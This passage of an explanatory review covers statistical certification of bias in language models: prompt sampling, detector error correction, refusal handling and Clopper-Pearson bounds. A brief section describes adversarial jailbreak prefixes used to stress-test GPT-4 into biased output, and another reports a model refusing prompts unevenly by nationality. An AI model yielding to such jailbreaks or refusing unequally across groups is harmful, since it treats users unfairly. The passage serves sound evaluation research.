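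Kocielnik and colleagues generated 7,236 sentences this way for 17 kinds of bias, including four new ones related to health. The sentences were longer than those from templates or crowd workers. They also had a more varied vocabulary than the crowd workers' sentences and cost much less.

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that their sentences are better than templates at detecting bias, especially against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once. The evidence is limited, because nobody knows how much bias the tested models have, and a method that finds more bias isn't necessarily more accurate. ChatGPT's sentences tended to be more positive than the others and were rarely toxic, so tests using them may miss bias that appears in hostile contexts. The tool also needs the tested model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide, and it doesn't test what the model would write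 in response to a user.

The sentences could still be useful for a certificate, as long as the draws are independent. When Tamkin and colleagues collected decision topics, they showed the model its earlier suggestions so that it would suggest different ones. This is a sensible way to get variety, but it makes each suggestion depend on the earlier ones, which violates the independence assumption behind the confidence interval. Sending ChatGPT a fresh request for each draw avoids this problem, but the prompt distribution is then whatever the current version of ChatGPT writes, and it changes when OpenAI updates the model.

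It is probably safer to generate a large pool of sentences once, publish it, and draw from it at random. Someone can then also check that the sentences in each pair differ only in the identity term, which isn't guaranteed when a model writes both.

### Prompts generated from structured data

A database can supply varied content without a second language model. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026), in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, generate prompts from knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts. The nodes are things such as drugs and diseases, and the links are relations such as "treats". The certificates are about correct answers, not bias, but the sampling method carries over. An earlier version of the work, *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (2024), describes the steps for medical questions:

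1. Pick a random piece of the graph with a given structure, for example a drug that treats one disease and is dangerous for people with another.
2. Pick one of five to seven question templates at random, such as "Which drug treats disease B but is contraindicated for disease A?"
3. Fill the slots, choosing at random among each item's synonyms.
4. Add background paragraphs about the items in random order, along with irrelevant ones about related items.

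These certificates are also local, since each fixes either the relations in the question or the item where the chain of facts starts. The question's content and wording still vary within those limits.

Shuffling and irrelevant paragraphs lowered GPT-4o's average bounds on the probability of a correct answer to general-knowledge questions from 0.80 to 0.89 without them to 0.62 to 0.74 with them. GPT-4o scored 0.88 on a fixed list of questions without this noise, so such a benchmark would not have revealed the weakness.

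Each certificate used 250 draws and took 10 to 20 minutes. Preparing the graph takes more work. Chaudhary and colleagues could use existing graphs, including a medical one with about four million links, but a tester interested in bias might have to build one that connects occupations with tasks and workplaces. People also have to write the question templates. A medical graph contains the correct answer to each question, but a bias certificate would still need a detector to identify biased responses.

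Designers of such a distribution must also decide how often each kind of prompt appears. In the general-knowledge graph, short chains of facts are more common than long ones. To keep short chains from dominating the sample, Chaudhary and colleagues first drew a chain length, with every length equally likely, and then drew a chain of that length. This is reasonable for a test of reasoning, but it doesn't reflect how often people ask long or short questions.

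### A worked example

Suppose that a company uses a language model to draft references and wants to know whether it treats men and women alike. It writes this template:

[phrasing] a [identity] [occupation] who is applying for a promotion.

The identity slot takes "male" or "female", and the occupation slot takes one of 40 job titles. The phrasing slot takes one of six openings, such as "Write a short reference for" or "I need a few sentences recommending". That makes 6 × 40 = 240 counterfactual prompt sets, or 480 prompts. Another slot for years of experience, from 1 to 30, would raise the number of sets to 7,200.

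With only 240 sets, someone can read them all and remove any where gender should affect the reference. They should also check the grammar. "A" works before both "male" and "female", but a comparison that included "Asian" would need "an", so the article would have to go inside the identity slot.

The sampling procedure is then:

1. Draw an occupation, using probabilities fixed in advance.
2. Draw one of the six phrasings, each with probability 1/6.
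3. Fill the template twice, once with "male" and once with "female", keeping everything else the same.
4. Collect the responses and the detector's verdict as before, then start again from step 1, until there are n verdicts.

Every draw uses both identity terms, so the term is not chosen at random. With 50 draws from 240 sets, some sets will almost certainly come up more than once. The tester should keep the repeats, because replacing them would make the draws depend on one another.

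The probability that this procedure certifies is

C = Σₒ Σₕ w(o) · (1/6) · c(o, h),

where w(o) is the probability of drawing occupation o, and c(o, h) is the probability that the detector finds no bias for that occupation with phrasing h. A certificate in the style of LLMCert-B would fix one occupation and one phrasing, and bound the corresponding c(o, h) averaged over random prefixes.

The choice of w can change C substantially, even when the model, template and detector stay the same. Suppose c is 0.99 for 36 of the occupations and 0.50 for the other four, whatever the phrasing. If all 40 are equally likely, C = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.50 ≈ 0.94. If those four occupations make up 40% of the references the company writes, then with matching weights C = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.50 ≈ 0.79. The company should therefore take the weights from records of what its users ask for, if it has them.

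A single certificate over the whole distribution takes 100 responses at 50 draws, but it would not show that four occupations account for most of the bias. Separate certificates for all 240 prompt sets would show this, but they would take 24,000 responses. One certificate per occupation, with the phrasing drawn at random, is a sensible compromise that takes 4,000 responses.

Varying the phrasing adds almost no running time. When Chaudhary and colleagues timed their *Lumos* programs, 99% of the time was spent waiting for the tested model to respond. The number of responses depends on the number of draws rather than the number of possible prompts. If the company uses six phrasings instead of one, the extra time goes into writing and checking the other five.

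## Deciding whether a set of responses is biased

A certificate's bounds depend only on how many prompt sets the bias detector passes, so the detector's mistakes affect the bounds. Chaudhary and colleagues used one detector for the BOLD pairs and another for the DecodingTrust pairs, and both have flaws large enough to change what a certificate means.

### The two detectors in LLMCert-B

The detector for the BOLD pairs uses a regard classifier, an existing model that scores how favourably a text portrays the people in it. It flags a pair as biased if the two scores differ by more than 0.85, or if either score is above 0.85. Chaudhary and colleagues added the second check to catch models that disparage men and women to a similar degree. The certificate therefore doesn't show whether a flagged pair reflects unequal treatment or similar disparagement of both groups.

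The DecodingTrust pairs use the agreement rule, which flags a set of responses if the model agrees with a stereotype for some groups but not others. The rule detects agreement and disagreement by looking for phrases such as "I agree" and "I disagree". A model that agrees with every stereotype about both groups gets a perfect score.

Chaudhary and colleagues compared the regard detector with human judgement. They picked 490 pairs of responses at random, 70 from each of seven models, and had three crowd workers label each pair. The detector matched the majority label 76% of the time. Its precision was 93%, meaning the workers agreed with 93% of its flags. Its recall was 50%, so it missed half of the pairs the workers considered biased. Chaudhary and colleagues report no such check for the agreement rule.

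### How detector errors shift a certificate

To correct a certificate, a tester also needs the false-positive rate, which is the share of unbiased pairs that the detector flags. Chaudhary and colleagues don't report this rate, but it can be calculated from their three figures. The calculation below is not in their paper. Let π be the share of the 490 pairs that the workers called biased.

1. With 50% recall, the detector caught 0.5π and missed 0.5π.
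2. With 93% precision, it made 7 false flags for every 93 correct ones, so its false flags came to 0.5π × 7/93 ≈ 0.038π.
3. The detector and the workers disagreed on 24% of pairs, so 0.5π + 0.038π = 0.24 and π ≈ 0.45.
4. False flags were therefore about 1.7% of all pairs. Since 55% of pairs were unbiased, the false-positive rate was 0.017/0.55 ≈ 3%.

Now suppose that the detector makes errors at the same rates in a new sample, where a share b of the pairs is truly biased. The share it flags is

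f = 0.50b + 0.03(1 − b) = 0.03 + 0.47b.

If it flags 10% of pairs, then b is about 15%. A certificate centred on 0.90 should have been centred on 0.85.

Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that low recall probably makes their bounds too high, but they also argue that combining many verdicts often averages out the detector's errors. This would be true if errors were equally likely in both directions, but this detector misses biased responses far more often than it flags unbiased ones. As the number of draws grows, the flagged share approaches 0.03 + 0.47b instead of b. In the example, 45 unflagged pairs out of 50 give a 95% interval of about 0.78 to 0.97, which still contains the true value of 0.85. With 900 out of 1,000, the interval narrows around the wrong value, to 0.88 to 0.92, and excludes the true one.

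Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show the same thing by simulation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their simulated judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and scored 1,000 answers at a time. Uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of it where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

The 15% figure is only an illustration, because the detector's error rates depend on the responses. Its false-positive rate must be below 3% on the bland completions in the BOLD pairs without a prefix, since at least 99% of those pairs passed, and its recall may differ there too. The human labels are also open to dispute. Chaudhary and colleagues looked at examples that only the detector had flagged and thought the responses were biased. If they are right about all such pairs, about 19% of pairs are biased when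 the detector flags 10%.

A detector can also react to the identity term itself. In *FairPair* (2024), Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick took a hostile sentence a model had written about a white man and changed "white" to "black". A standard toxicity classifier then rated it 14% more likely to be toxic and 43% more likely to be an insult. Such a detector could flag two responses as biased when they differ only in the identity term. *FairPair* avoids this problem by rewriting one response so that both refer to the same person before comparing them.

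### Differences that arise by chance

The agreement rule would mislead even if it recognised every agreement correctly. LLMCert-B takes only one response to each prompt, so a model whose responses don't depend on the group will sometimes agree for one group and not the other by chance. If the model agrees 20% of the time, the rule will flag 32% of pairs, using the earlier formula (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

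Now suppose that the model agrees 10% of the time for one group and 30% for the other. The rule flags 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 34% of pairs. Reliably telling 32% from 34% would take nearly 9,000 draws from each model. For any two agreement rates p and q, with average m and difference d, the flagged share is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = 2m(1 − m) + d²/2.

Only the last term reflects unequal treatment, and a difference of 20 percentage points adds just 2 points to the result.

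| Agreement rate, first group | Agreement rate, second group | Share of pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 32% |
| 10% | 30% | 34% |
| 0% | 40% | 40% |

The model in the second row endorses stereotypes about only one group, yet the rule flags it less than a third as often as the even-handed model in the third row. The certificate mostly measures how often a model agrees with stereotypes at all, which is useful to know but which a tester could measure directly.

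With two groups, a model that ignores race can have any C from 0.5 to 1 under this rule. Every average interval that Chaudhary and colleagues report for two groups extends above 0.5, so none rules out a model that ignores race. Without a prefix, 11.3% of Vicuna-13B's pairs were flagged, which is what one would expect if the model agreed about 6% of the time for every group.

The two responses may not be fully independent. If some prefixes make a model more agreeable towards both groups, chance will produce fewer mismatches than the formula predicts. Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the randomness, but Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues point out that a model's most likely response can be harmless while slightly less likely ones are terrible. Chaudhary and colleagues found that temperature hardly affected their bounds, but they tested this on BOLD pairs with the regard detector.

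### Repeating each prompt

To separate bias from chance, a tester can collect several responses to each prompt and compare rates. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) makes the general point that a study with one response per prompt tends to overestimate the effect of the prompt's wording, because it counts random variation as part of that effect.

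Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues built this comparison into their metric. They had six older models continue sentences about John or Jane, who had the same job, and used 100 continuations of each sentence. After rewriting the John continuations to be about Jane, they computed the average dissimilarity between the two sets, B, and the average dissimilarity within each set, V₁ and V₂. Their metric is

F = B² / (V₁V₂).

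A value of F near 1 means John's continuations differ from Jane's no more than the continuations within each set differ from one another. Larger models, such as InstructGPT, had smaller raw differences between the two sets than smaller models did, but higher values of F, because their responses varied less. The differences were statistically significant for every model except GPT-2. Continuations about John more often mentioned finance and technical competence, while those about Jane more often mentioned family and hobbies.

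*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the parity gap, with 25 responses to each prompt. The parity gap is the rate at which the model favours one group minus the rate at which it favours the other, averaged over prompts. Unlike the agreement rule, it would be zero on average for a model that agreed 20% of the time regardless of group. But the gap can be positive or negative on each prompt, so prejudice against men on some prompts can cancel out prejudice against women on others.

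A certificate needs a verdict for each draw, so the tester could take 25 responses to each prompt and flag a set if the two agreement rates differ by at least 20 percentage points. This rule would flag the even-handed model, whose rates are both 20%, in about 11% of draws, and the model with rates of 10% and 30% in about 57%. That separates the models far better than flag rates of 32% and 34%, but it takes 2,500 responses per certificate instead of 100.

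Without collecting new responses, the tester can also count how often the model agreed for the first group only and how often for the second group only. In 100 pairs, the even-handed model would average 16 of each, while the unequal model would average 7 and 27. Publishing these two counts would reveal most of what the agreement rule hides, at least when the bias runs mainly in one direction.

### Refusals that count as fairness

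Some of the unbiased verdicts for GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Llama models were refusals. Counting a refusal as unbiased makes sense when the prompt asks the model to endorse a stereotype, but much less sense when the model is used to draft references, because a model that refused every request would get a C of 1.

A worse problem arises when a model refuses more often for one group. The agreement rule counts a refusal as a response that doesn't agree, so a pair passes if the model refuses to discuss one group and politely disagrees with the stereotype about the other. Many audits remove refusals before scoring, which hides the difference completely. *Position* (2026) argues that this makes fairness results too optimistic, because the safety systems that produce refusals can treat groups unequally.

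Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested whether putting the refusals back would help. They collected 720 responses from three small open-weight models to prompts about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. Some prompts asked how the model would feel about something, such as renting a room to the person, and others asked what should be done, for example about housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused any prompts. It refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans when asked how it would feel, and 58 and 33 when asked what should be done.

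They then ran all the refusals through seven bias detectors: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges. None of them detected the gap. One word list, HurtLex, appeared to detect it, but only because the list contains the word "can" and the software split "can't" into "can" and "t". Two of the judges flagged most responses, and the other two rated nearly all refusals as unbiased. Including refusals therefore made the treatment of North Koreans look better. The Llama judge had flagged responses about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as those about Americans in the first set, and this ratio fell to 2.03 with refusals included.

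The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and an unusual set of prompts, so we can infer little from it about how common uneven refusals are. The explanation applies more generally. Each of these detectors scores one response at a time, and a polite refusal contains nothing offensive, so the unfairness appears only when someone compares the groups. A certificate's detector can make that comparison because it receives the whole set, but to catch uneven refusals it has to treat a refusal as an outcome instead of as harmless text.

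Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the rate of biased content among the remaining responses. This could mean issuing one certificate for differences in refusal and another for differences in content. They also suggest a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer. In the first set, the model began by noting that it was an AI in 28 of its 160 answers to American prompts and 8 of its 137 answers to North Korean prompts.

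Even counting refusals takes care. The first version of the refusal filter looked for "can't" with a straight apostrophe, but Llama used a curly one in 20 of its refusals to North Korean prompts. The filter missed these, so the ratio of refusal rates in the second set came out as 1.15 instead of 1.76.

Neutral answers can hide bias. When Marcuzzi and colleagues let models choose a neutral option, the models picked a group less often, but when they did pick one, their choices were still heavily skewed.

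### Equal access, different tone

Equal refusal rates don't guarantee equal treatment either. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B for career advice using 30 prompts. Each prompt began with one of eight self-descriptions combining two ages, two genders and two national origins, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused anyone. The researchers then measured the tone of the advice with a standard sentiment scorer and word lists, including 18 hedging terms such as "might" and "perhaps".

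GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men (0.73 hedges per 100 words) than with older US-born women (0.40 per 100 words; p = 0.012). Llama's advice had a lower sentiment score for older immigrant women (0.55) than for younger immigrant men (0.75; p = 0.047).

These differences may well be noise. The eight identities make 28 pairs, and Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared every pair on four measures for each of two models. Of these 224 comparisons, about 11 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. They didn't correct for this, and no reported p-value would remain significant after a standard correction, even one for just the 28 pairs on one measure. They also took only one response per prompt, although a low temperature of 0.2 reduced the randomness. The hedging difference is about half a word in a 150-word answer. They rightly describe the results as exploratory.

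The audit's design is more useful than its findings, since a refusal count would have given both models a perfect score whatever the tone of their advice. Word lists are a crude way to detect what a refusal count misses, however, because they don't capture differences in substance. For example, a model that Demir and colleagues had trained gave long, confident and friendly answers about both a male and a female change-management executive. It described the man's role and added that gender doesn't matter, but it said that the woman's role also included championing inclusion and that women have stronger empathy.

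### Using a language model as the detector

To catch differences like this, many researchers now use a judge, which is a language model instructed to assess the responses. Demir and colleagues had three judges rate responses from 0 to 4 on four questions, including whether the advice or tone would change if the person belonged to the other group. On prompts where identity shouldn't matter, all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. But most ratings were near the top of the scale, so the judges would often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement averaged only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each judge also received only one response and had to infer what the response for the other group would be.

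Other checks have gone better. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), the judge Opus 4.8 matched a human annotator on 98.8% of 720 items from areas such as hiring and housing. It called 6 of the 415 equal-treatment items unequal and 1 of the 305 unequal-treatment items equal. The annotator, one of the paper's authors, couldn't see the judge's labels but knew the study's hypotheses, so the true error rates may be higher.

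Judges also have trouble with borderline cases. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini, run twice on the same 200 responses, gave the same stereotype label 94% of the time, and that most of the labels that changed were close to the cut-off score. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people and the judge broadly agreed on which responses were more biased, but people rated the responses that the judge scored low as more biased than the judge did. A detector based on such a judge could easily miss subtle bias.

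Judge quality evidently varies a great deal with the model and the task. Among the judges that Kashif and colleagues used, the two Gemma 3 models flagged most responses, while Mistral 7B flagged none in the second set. A tester therefore can't reuse an error rate from another paper. For a certificate, it also seems sensible to show the judge every response in the set, in more than one order, with the identity terms replaced by the same neutral word.

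### Correcting for the detector's errors

If a tester knows how often the detector errs, the correction is simple. Lee and colleagues use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. Applied to bias, it is

Ĉ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p̂ is the share of sets that the detector passes, q₁ is the probability that it passes an unbiased set, and q₀ is the probability that it flags a biased one. For the regard detector, q₁ is about 0.97 and q₀ is 0.50. If it passes 90% of sets, then Ĉ = 0.40/0.47 ≈ 0.85, as before. With these error rates, the uncorrected figure is too high whenever the true C is below about 0.94, and too low above that.

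Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates, which a tester must estimate from human labels. With 45 passes in 50 draws and the 490 labelled pairs, the interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.99, roughly twice the width of the uncorrected one. Nearly all of the extra width comes from dividing by 0.47, so at 50 draws a better detector would help much more than more labels. In their simulations, the corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. But the interval relies on a normal approximation, so it lacks the strict guarantee of a Clopper-Pearson interval.

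*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same idea to a pass-or-fail test. Suppose a company will accept a model only if fewer than 10% of pairs are biased. If exactly 10% were biased, the regard detector would flag only 0.03 + 0.47 × 0.10 ≈ 7.7% of pairs, so the company should compare the flagged share with 7.7% instead of 10%. The test then lowers the limit further to allow for sampling error in both the verdicts and the human labels. With 50 draws, the limit drops to about 1.3%, so a single flagged pair would fail the model.

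Since a correction needs human labels anyway, a tester could skip the detector and have people label the sampled pairs. Both papers derive conditions for when a detector is worth using, and the regard detector doesn't meet them. For any true rate of bias, labelling a given number of randomly drawn pairs gives a more precise estimate than using those labels to calibrate this detector, even with unlimited automated verdicts. A judge with the error rates in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* would easily meet the conditions if C were about 0.85. The calculation also changes if the same labels can calibrate hundreds of certificates, as they might for the 250 BOLD pairs.

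That kind of reuse is risky because the formula assumes that the detector errs at the same rates everywhere, which the BOLD results without a prefix contradict. Prediction-powered inference makes a different assumption, and Feng and colleagues found that it was usually better at passing models that deserved to pass. It takes the detector's average in the new sample and adds the average gap between human and detector labels in the checked sample. In the 490 pairs, people called 45% biased and the detector flagged 24%. Adding that 21-point gap to a flagged rate of 10% gives 31%, about twice the formula's 15%. Lee and colleagues show that this method goes wrong when bias is more common in the checked sample than in the new one, as it probably is here.

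The safest approach is to have people label a random subset of the certificate's own draws, so that neither assumption has to carry over from other data. Feng and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, but note that this is harder to justify on subjective tasks, where people disagree. A corrected certificate estimates how often a particular group of annotators would call the responses unbiased, so the tester should publish who the annotators were and what instructions they followed.

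## Computing the bounds and reading the certificate

The bounds depend only on n, the number of prompt sets in the sample, and k, the number that the detector passed. The tester then finds which values of C, the probability that the detector passes a randomly drawn set, are compatible with n and k. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method does this, and it suits certificates because its guarantee holds however small the sample is.

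### Deriving the interval

Suppose that C equals some value p. Each draw then passes with probability p. If the draws are independent, the number of passes X follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(X = j) = (n choose j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence with j passes, and "n choose j" is the number of such sequences.

A value of p is implausibly low if a model with that p would hardly ever get k or more passes. It is implausibly high if such a model would hardly ever get k or fewer. At 95% confidence, "hardly ever" means 2.5% of the time in each direction. The lower bound p_L and the upper bound p_U are the values exactly at those limits:

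Σ (j = k to n) (n choose j) · p_Lʲ · (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025,

Σ (j = 0 to k) (n choose j) · p_Uʲ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025.

If every set passes, no value of p is too high, so the upper bound is 1. The first sum then has only one term, p_Lⁿ, so p_L = 0.025^(1/n).

With 50 draws, the results are:

- **50 passes:** p_L = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929, so the interval is (0.929, 1). A model with C = 0.929 would still pass all 50 sets 2.5% of the time.
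- **49 passes:** The upper bound solves 1 − p⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives 0.9995. The lower bound solves p⁵⁰ + 50p⁴⁹(1 − p) = 0.025, which gives about 0.894.
- **45 passes:** The sums have too many terms to solve by hand. A computer gives about (0.78, 0.97).

Most statistical software computes the bounds from the beta distribution. The lower bound is the 2.5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and the upper bound is the 97.5% quantile of one with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *RubricWorld* (2026), which uses one-sided versions of these formulas to test changes to a grading rubric, notes that the beta distribution is only a computational device here and doesn't represent prior beliefs.

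*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) contains a short proof that the lower bound exceeds the true C less than 2.5% of the time. This can happen only if k is so high that a model with that C would reach it less than 2.5% of the time. If one value of k is that high, so is every larger value, so the probability of getting any of them is the probability of reaching the smallest, which is below 2.5%. The same argument applies to the upper bound, so the interval misses C less than 5% of the time.

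Statisticians call this interval "exact". As *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) explains, the word means that the method uses exact binomial probabilities and that the guarantee holds for finite samples, not that the interval contains C exactly 95% of the time. Because k has to be a whole number, the interval usually contains C more often than that. For example, if C is 0.95, intervals from 50 draws contain it 98.8% of the time.

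Chaudhary and colleagues checked this by simulation. For each of 11 values of C from 0 to 1, they simulated 1,000 certificates of 50 draws each, and more than 95% of the intervals contained the true value at every C. This confirms the arithmetic, but the simulated draws were independent by construction, so the check couldn't show whether draws from a real model are independent.

### What independence requires

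The draws must be independent and come from the same prompt distribution. The responses within a set can be related, because the detector gives only one verdict per set.

The number of passes follows a binomial distribution even if some prompt sets are more likely than others to draw out bias. In *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models*, the first version of the LLMCert-B paper, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) justified the binomial distribution by saying that similar prompt sets have similar probabilities of bias, which is a stricter condition than necessary. Suppose a model always passes with half of the possible prefixes and passes 50% of the time with the other half. It then passes on a fresh random draw with probability 0.75, and the number of passes in n such draws is still binomial.

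Several practical mistakes break independence. A tester might put all the prompts in one conversation, so that the model sees its earlier answers. They might choose the next prompt after looking at the last verdict, or draw one wording and reuse it for many trials. The vendor might also update the model halfway through, so the later draws would have a different C.

### How many draws a certificate needs

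For a flawless run, setting 0.025^(1/n) equal to the desired lower bound gives the number of draws needed.

| Desired lower bound at 95% confidence | Draws needed if every set passes |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 368 |
| 0.999 | 3,688 |

Cutting the tolerated rate of bias by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many draws. A lower bound of 0.99 takes 368 draws if no set in the sample is biased, and 555 if one is.

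If only the lower bound matters, the tester can assign the whole 5% error allowance to it, and 299 flawless draws are enough for a lower bound of 0.99. The tester has to choose this before seeing the verdicts, and the certificate's upper bound is then 1.

A model can meet the standard and still fail to earn the certificate. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that a system with a given true error rate will earn one, and the same calculation works for bias. A model with C = 0.995 exceeds the 0.99 standard, but it passes 368 sets in a row only 0.995³⁶⁸ ≈ 16% of the time. For an 80% chance of certifying this model at 0.99, the tester needs about 2,500 draws, of which up to 15 can fail.

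Sampling on this scale is practical. At the speed Chaudhary and colleagues report, 368 draws would take roughly 7 to 15 minutes and 3,688 draws between one and two and a half hours. They settled on 50 because the average bounds for Mistral 7B changed little with more draws. That is a weak justification for a model that rarely fails. If no draw produces a biased response, the highest rate of bias consistent with the certificate is 7.1% after 50 draws, 3.6% after 100 and 0.4% after 1,000. The difference between 7.1% and 0.4% could determine whether a company deploys the model, even though it looks small on a chart that runs from 0 to 1. The bias program in *Lumos* specifies 1,000 draws, which is a better default.

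### What LLMCert-B found

LLMCert-B's results are now mostly of historical interest because its nine models date from 2023 and 2024. With random prefixes, every model had average bounds of about (0.92, 1) on the BOLD pairs. Results varied more on the DecodingTrust pairs, which concern stereotypes.

| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Average bounds with random prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 95.4% | 0.85–0.97 |
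| Vicuna 13B | 88.7% | 0.71–0.92 |
| Llama 2 7B | 97.5% | 0.79–0.96 |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% | 0.92–1 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 0.91–1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.6% | 0.92–1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.6% | 0.93–1 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.93–1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93–1 |

Six of the nine models are at or very near (0.93, 1), the best result that 50 draws can give, so the certificates can't rank them. Llama 2 7B is the only model whose rate without a prefix lies outside its average bounds, and the gap is slight. The table contains little evidence that random prefixes cause bias.

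Adversarial prefixes had a larger effect. Chaudhary and colleagues started from a popular jailbreak, inserted instructions from a second one at random, and replaced about 1% of the tokens with random ones. On the BOLD pairs, GPT-4's average bounds fell to 0.80–0.96. GPT-4 had given unbiased responses 99.9% of the time with the unmodified jailbreak, so a benchmark that used only that jailbreak would have missed the weakness. This is the best evidence in the paper for testing a distribution of prompts instead of a fixed list. However, Chaudhary and colleagues had added text encouraging gender bias to the jailbreak, so the bounds measure how well GPT-4 resists pressure to be biased and are weak evidence of how it treats ordinary users.

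No bias certificates of this kind seem to have been published for models from 2025 or 2026. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues certify Qwen-3 4B, but for leaking private email addresses rather than for bias. They also write that major companies have adopted statistical certification, citing Amazon's technical report on its Nova 2 models, but they don't say that Amazon used it to test for bias. An Amazon-funded research centre supported their work.

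### Averages, misses and the 0.93 floor

The bounds in the table are averages over 48 certificates, and those for BOLD are averages over 250. Each certificate has 95% confidence, but this does not guarantee 95% confidence in the average of their bounds. An average can also hide large differences between sentences. The first version of the paper reported bounds on the rate of biased responses instead of unbiased ones. GPT-4's bounds under the adversarial prefixes averaged 0.05–0.16 in that version, but 46 of the 250 sentences had a lower bound above 0.11, and 94 had an upper bound below 0.09.

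A tester who wants the average over the 250 sentences can estimate it far more precisely by pooling the verdicts. Suppose the detector flags 62 of the 12,500 sets, each for a different sentence. Averaging the 250 pairs of bounds gives about (0.92, 1.00), while a single Clopper-Pearson interval on the pooled verdicts gives about (0.994, 0.996).

Another mistake is to treat all 250 certificates as correct. At 95% confidence, up to about 12 of them may miss the true value, and the results don't show which. The actual number is probably lower because the intervals are conservative, but the problem gets worse when someone singles out the most alarming certificate. If C were exactly 0.95 for every sentence, about three of the 250 certificates would still have an upper bound below 0.95 by chance. A reader who looked only at those three would wrongly conclude that the model has trouble with certain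 sentences.

To make all the certificates hold at once, a tester can divide the error allowance among them. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) does this for a large family of Clopper-Pearson bounds. With 250 certificates, each gets an allowance of 0.05/250 = 0.0002, or 0.0001 in each direction. Fifty draws without a failure then give a lower bound of 0.0001^(1/50) ≈ 0.832, compared with 0.929 without the correction. Raising the number of draws to 125 restores the bound to 0.929, so joint confidence in all 250 certificates requires only two and a half times as many responses. The correction is valid even if the certificates are related to one another.

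The third common mistake is to read the certificate (0.929, 1) as "this model is unbiased 93% of the time". The detector found no bias in any of the 50 sets, so the observed unbiased rate was 100%. The lower bound of 0.929 comes entirely from the sample size, and every model with no detected bias in 50 sets gets it. Models can get this certificate even when their rates of biased responses differ fiftyfold. A model with C = 0.999 gets it 95% of the time, one with C = 0.99 gets it 61% of the time, and one with C = 0.95 gets it 8% of the time.

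For the same reason, one vendor's 0.99 and another's 0.93 may differ only because the vendors used different numbers of draws. To compare two models, a tester should use the same number of draws for both, and preferably the same prompts, and then check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The first version of the method did not fix the number of draws in advance. Chaudhary and colleagues set a threshold of 10% for the rate of bias, with a safety margin of one percentage point. Their program worked like this:

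1. Draw at least 50 prompt sets and compute the Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate of bias.
2. If the upper bound is below 0.09, stop and label the model unbiased for this sentence.
3. If the lower bound is above 0.11, stop and label it biased.
4. Otherwise, draw more sets and compute the interval again.
5. After 200 sets, give up and label the result inconclusive.

This saves money because clear cases end early. It also allows an inconclusive result, which many bias tests lack. But the 5% error allowance covers a single interval from a sample whose size doesn't depend on the results. Each time the program checks the data again, an unlucky run of verdicts can produce a wrong answer, and the program then stops before further draws can correct it.

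Suppose that the true rate of bias is exactly 10% and the program computes a new interval after every draw from the 50th to the 200th. By direct calculation, it would label the model unbiased about 3.7% of the time. A single check after 200 draws would make this mistake about 0.4% of the time. A 95% interval is supposed to limit errors in this direction to 2.5%, so repeated checks break the guarantee, though not by much. The margin and the limit of 200 draws both help keep the error rate down. With neither, a program testing this model would be certain to reach a wrong verdict eventually.

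The paper describes no correction for repeated looks at the data. The margin makes each label harder to assign, but Chaudhary and colleagues don't present it as a correction, and it doesn't change the bounds they report alongside the labels. In a revised version, they removed the threshold and reported only the bounds, and LLMCert-B fixes the number of draws at 50. That solves the problem as long as nobody adds draws after seeing a disappointing result.

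A tester who wants to stop early can decide in advance when to check the results and divide the error allowance among those checks. With checks after 50, 100, 150 and 200 draws, each interval needs 98.75% confidence. A run with no failures then gives a lower bound of 0.903 at the first check and 0.975 at the last, compared with 0.929 and 0.982 without the correction. Statisticians have also developed intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks, but they are somewhat wider.

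### Random prompts and random answers

LLMCert-B takes one response per prompt, so its bounds cover the combined randomness of drawing the prompts and sampling the model's responses. If c(x) is the probability that the detector passes the responses to a prompt set x, then C is the average of c(x) over the prompt distribution.

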